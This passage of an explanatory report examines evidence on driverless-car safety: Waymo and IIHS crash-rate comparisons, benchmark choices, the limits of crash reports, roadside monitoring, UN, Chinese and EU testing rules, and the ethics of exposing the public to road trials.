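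An independent study reached a similar overall conclusion with fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and other irrelevant reports, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than for human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

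Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain San Francisco's smaller reduction.

### How much depends on the benchmark

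Several choices affect how large Waymo's advantage looks.

Many human drivers do not report their crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from police records and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities.

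Location has a larger effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the traffic data are annual averages.

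A comparison can also go wrong by mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a robotaxi fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70 per cent worse.

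Some critics object to comparing robotaxis with average drivers. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA considers them far too low a standard. Waymo compares its cars with the traffic now on the road, but a city deciding whether to replace professional drivers needs a comparison with those drivers. Waymo says no public data would allow a reliable comparison with taxi drivers across many types of crash.

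A group called Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Such a comparison would need to define serious injury the same way for both fleets, and it would still depend on very few Waymo crashes.

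Empty cars also make injury rates a less direct measure of how well the software drives, because a robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash, so they do not mean that 42 per cent of Waymo's advantage disappears.

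The disagreement over what this evidence proves is partly about who did the analysis. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we do not know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view, though someone interviewed for the article agreed that it would be better if outsiders did the analysis. The IIHS study has since provided an outside analysis. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas where they operate. That evidence does not cover companies that keep their mileage secret, or driving in snow, which is rare in the cities studied.

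### Why crash counts say little about causes

A crash count with a reliable mileage figure is good evidence of how often crashes happen. Crash reports without mileage are much weaker evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such reports as a way to monitor safety events, and says that studies that account for exposure provide stronger comparisons. Even with mileage, the same crash rate can have many causes.

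According to Waymo's figures, its cars were involved in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, when 169 would be expected at the human rate. That is a 48 per cent reduction, much smaller than the 96 per cent at intersections. The cars may brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, or they may be unable to do much about a distracted driver.

In Jang's study, driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. A low ratio could mean that the cars rarely hit anyone, that other drivers hit them unusually often, or both. Jang found no sign that other drivers hit them unusually often, since the driverless cars were stationary no more often than human-driven cars in these crashes. But a car can brake abruptly and still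 be moving when it is hit, so this does not rule out that explanation.

The crash reports are of limited help because the companies write them. Jang used an AI model to classify the written descriptions of 2,450 crashes and compared the results with the other entries on the forms. In at least 18 per cent of crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description did not mention it. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only 7. Jang thinks the model followed the companies' wording. The study is a preprint by a single author, and some of the errors may come from the model rather than the wording.

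A tow recorded on the form also does not necessarily mean the crash was serious, since a company may tow a slightly damaged car that can no longer drive itself. In 791 crashes, only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Engineers can use closed testing to investigate the cause of a crash on public roads. For example, they could use the logs of a rear-end crash to recreate the approach on a track, with a robotic target behind the car, and change only how hard the car brakes. This would show whether gentler braking would have prevented the collision. They would still need data from public roads to learn how often people follow that closely.

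### Monitoring from the roadside

Cities can also collect their own evidence instead of relying on self-driving car companies. In September 2026, Washington DC selected AIWaysion to monitor the cars at two busy intersections, starting in January 2027. *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that the system will use computer vision to track the cars' paths and compare their behaviour with that of human drivers.

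Such a system can record near misses and uneventful crossings, most of which never appear in a crash report. At a single intersection, near misses are the only practical measure of safety. Suppose 200 robotaxis pass each day, each driving a tenth of a mile in view of the cameras. At Waymo's average rate, they would have one injury crash there about every 200 years. Intersections are more dangerous than average, but the wait would still be very long.

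The city could instead measure the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. To estimate a crash rate from near misses, it would also need to know how often a near miss turns into a crash. Robotaxis may react faster than people, so the same gap could be less dangerous for them. Like the equipment at Mcity, the cameras can't show why a car braked.

Recordings from two Washington intersections could help test Millard-Ball's prediction about pedestrians if the city also has recordings from before autonomous cars became common. However, the two intersections might not represent the rest of the city.

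China has built instrumentation into whole networks of public roads. *Chongqing's 'digital roads' serve as training grounds for smarter vehicles*, an article in the state newspaper People's Daily, describes a 50-kilometre network of highways, interchanges and neighbourhood streets in Chongqing. In one demonstration, roadside sensors detected a pedestrian stepping onto a crosswalk, and the system signalled an approaching car to slow down. More than 1,000 vehicles have connected to the network, including private cars and delivery vehicles, and 15 carmakers have taken part in joint tests. The article gives no failure or crash rates.

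Roadside sensors add data about traffic that a car can't detect from its own position, but they also make the car harder to judge. If it stops for a pedestrian because a roadside sensor sent a warning, the test does not show that its own cameras would have detected the pedestrian in time. A developer that plans to sell the car elsewhere should repeat the test with the connection switched off.

Chinese policy calls a place like this a "scenario", a bounded real-world environment where companies can test and improve a technology before it is commercially viable. Stokols (2026), in *China's Scenario-based Innovation*, contrasts this with a regulatory sandbox, where the authorities relax certain rules. In a scenario, a Chinese city may provide roads and data or become the company's first customer. That support makes testing easier, but it may also give officials a stake in the project's success.

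### How rules combine the evidence

The United Nations has developed a method that requires several kinds of evidence before a country approves a self-driving vehicle. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version with three parts: an audit supported by simulation, track tests and a drive on public roads. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, the UN's new rules also require monitoring after deployment and a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life.

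Simulation and track tests have their usual roles, and the track results also help check the simulation's accuracy. The public road test works like a driving test for the car. An audit examines how the manufacturer finds and controls risks, and whether its evidence supports its claims. In-service monitoring can reveal problems that the earlier tests did not include.

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues point out that the tests before approval, even together, don't show how a car deals with real human behaviour in critical or unusual situations. Road tests involve real people but mostly in ordinary encounters, while track tests stage dangerous encounters but use dummies.

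Their own tests in France illustrate the problem. To test whether a car could anticipate a pedestrian crossing, they used a dummy that turned its head towards the car before crossing. The car treated the apparent eye contact as a reason to brake. A manufacturer could tune its software to pass this test, but real pedestrians may step out while looking at a phone. In other tests, a cyclist dummy made no unexpected moves, so the car had nothing to predict.

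The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the new regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as approved, but they were not yet in force in early October 2026.

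Countries in the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it from that date. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

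China makes closed testing a condition for access to public roads. Under national rules issued in 2021, developers had to test their vehicles on a closed course and submit a report from a recognised testing body before applying for a road-test permit. Passing the closed test shows that a car can handle the required situations, but road testing is still needed to find out how it handles situations the closed test did not include.

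The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems in general, including Articles 57 and 58 on regulatory sandboxes. Member states originally had until August 2026 to each have a sandbox, as Stokols notes. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the authority can stop a test if the company can't adequately reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to other people. Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public purposes, including safer transport.

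Article 60 covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The company needs an approved plan and normally has up to six months, which can be extended by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent from the people who take part.

These articles have limited relevance to self-driving cars, because the 2024 Act leaves most vehicle safety requirements to separate EU laws. They matter more for AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water and electricity. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

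A consent requirement is hard to apply to such systems. A city that tests a learned controller on its traffic lights, for example, can't ask every driver who approaches the junction. The Act requires consent from people who participate in a test, but it is unclear whether someone driving through counts as a participant.

### Consent and the cost of delay

The strongest objection to testing on public roads is that it exposes people to risk without their consent. A pedestrian bears some of the risk, may gain nothing from the test and can't avoid it without staying off the street. Even if the cars reduce the total number of injuries, they may injure someone a human driver would not have hit. A company should not be able to impose that risk just because it expects other people to benefit.

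Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reproduces an argument that compares road testing with drug trials. If a patient dies in a trial of a cancer drug, the company can't escape the rules by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Drug trials also usually have independent committees that can stop them, and participants who know what they have agreed to.

The strongest case for testing on public roads is that human drivers already cause harm. Pedestrians have not individually consented to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers, just as they have not consented to share it with self-driving cars. If self-driving cars are safer, keeping them off the road also imposes a risk on people who did not choose it. Waymo estimates that at its current mileage, its cars prevent one crash with serious injuries or deaths every eight days. On that estimate, stopping the service for a year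 would lead to about 46 more such crashes.

That estimate assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile driven by an average human. The true saving could be smaller, because some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and an empty robotaxi on its way to a customer may not replace a human-driven mile. The estimate also applies to a service with a long safety record, so a company with a new, untested car can't use Waymo's results to claim that delaying its own car would lead to more deaths.

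Waymo could not have known its crash rate before it drove on public roads. Its benchmark for human drivers is about four injury crashes per million miles, so a small fleet that was twice as dangerous would be involved in about four more than human drivers over a million miles. If the fleet were as safe as Waymo's, it would avoid about three, and the trial would provide evidence for expanding a service that could prevent many more. A small trial can therefore be worthwhile even when the company is unsure about safety, provided that it has done the closed tests first and will stop if the car performs badly.

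This calculation adds up injuries across everyone, so it does not explain why any particular person should be exposed to the trial. A public vote could give residents some control. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Jackie Fielder, a San Francisco supervisor, urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether self-driving cars can operate in their communities. A vote would not amount to individual consent, because if the cars were approved, opponents and visitors who had no vote would still have to share the streets with them. To make an informed choice, voters would also need the mileage and crash data that most companies do not publish.
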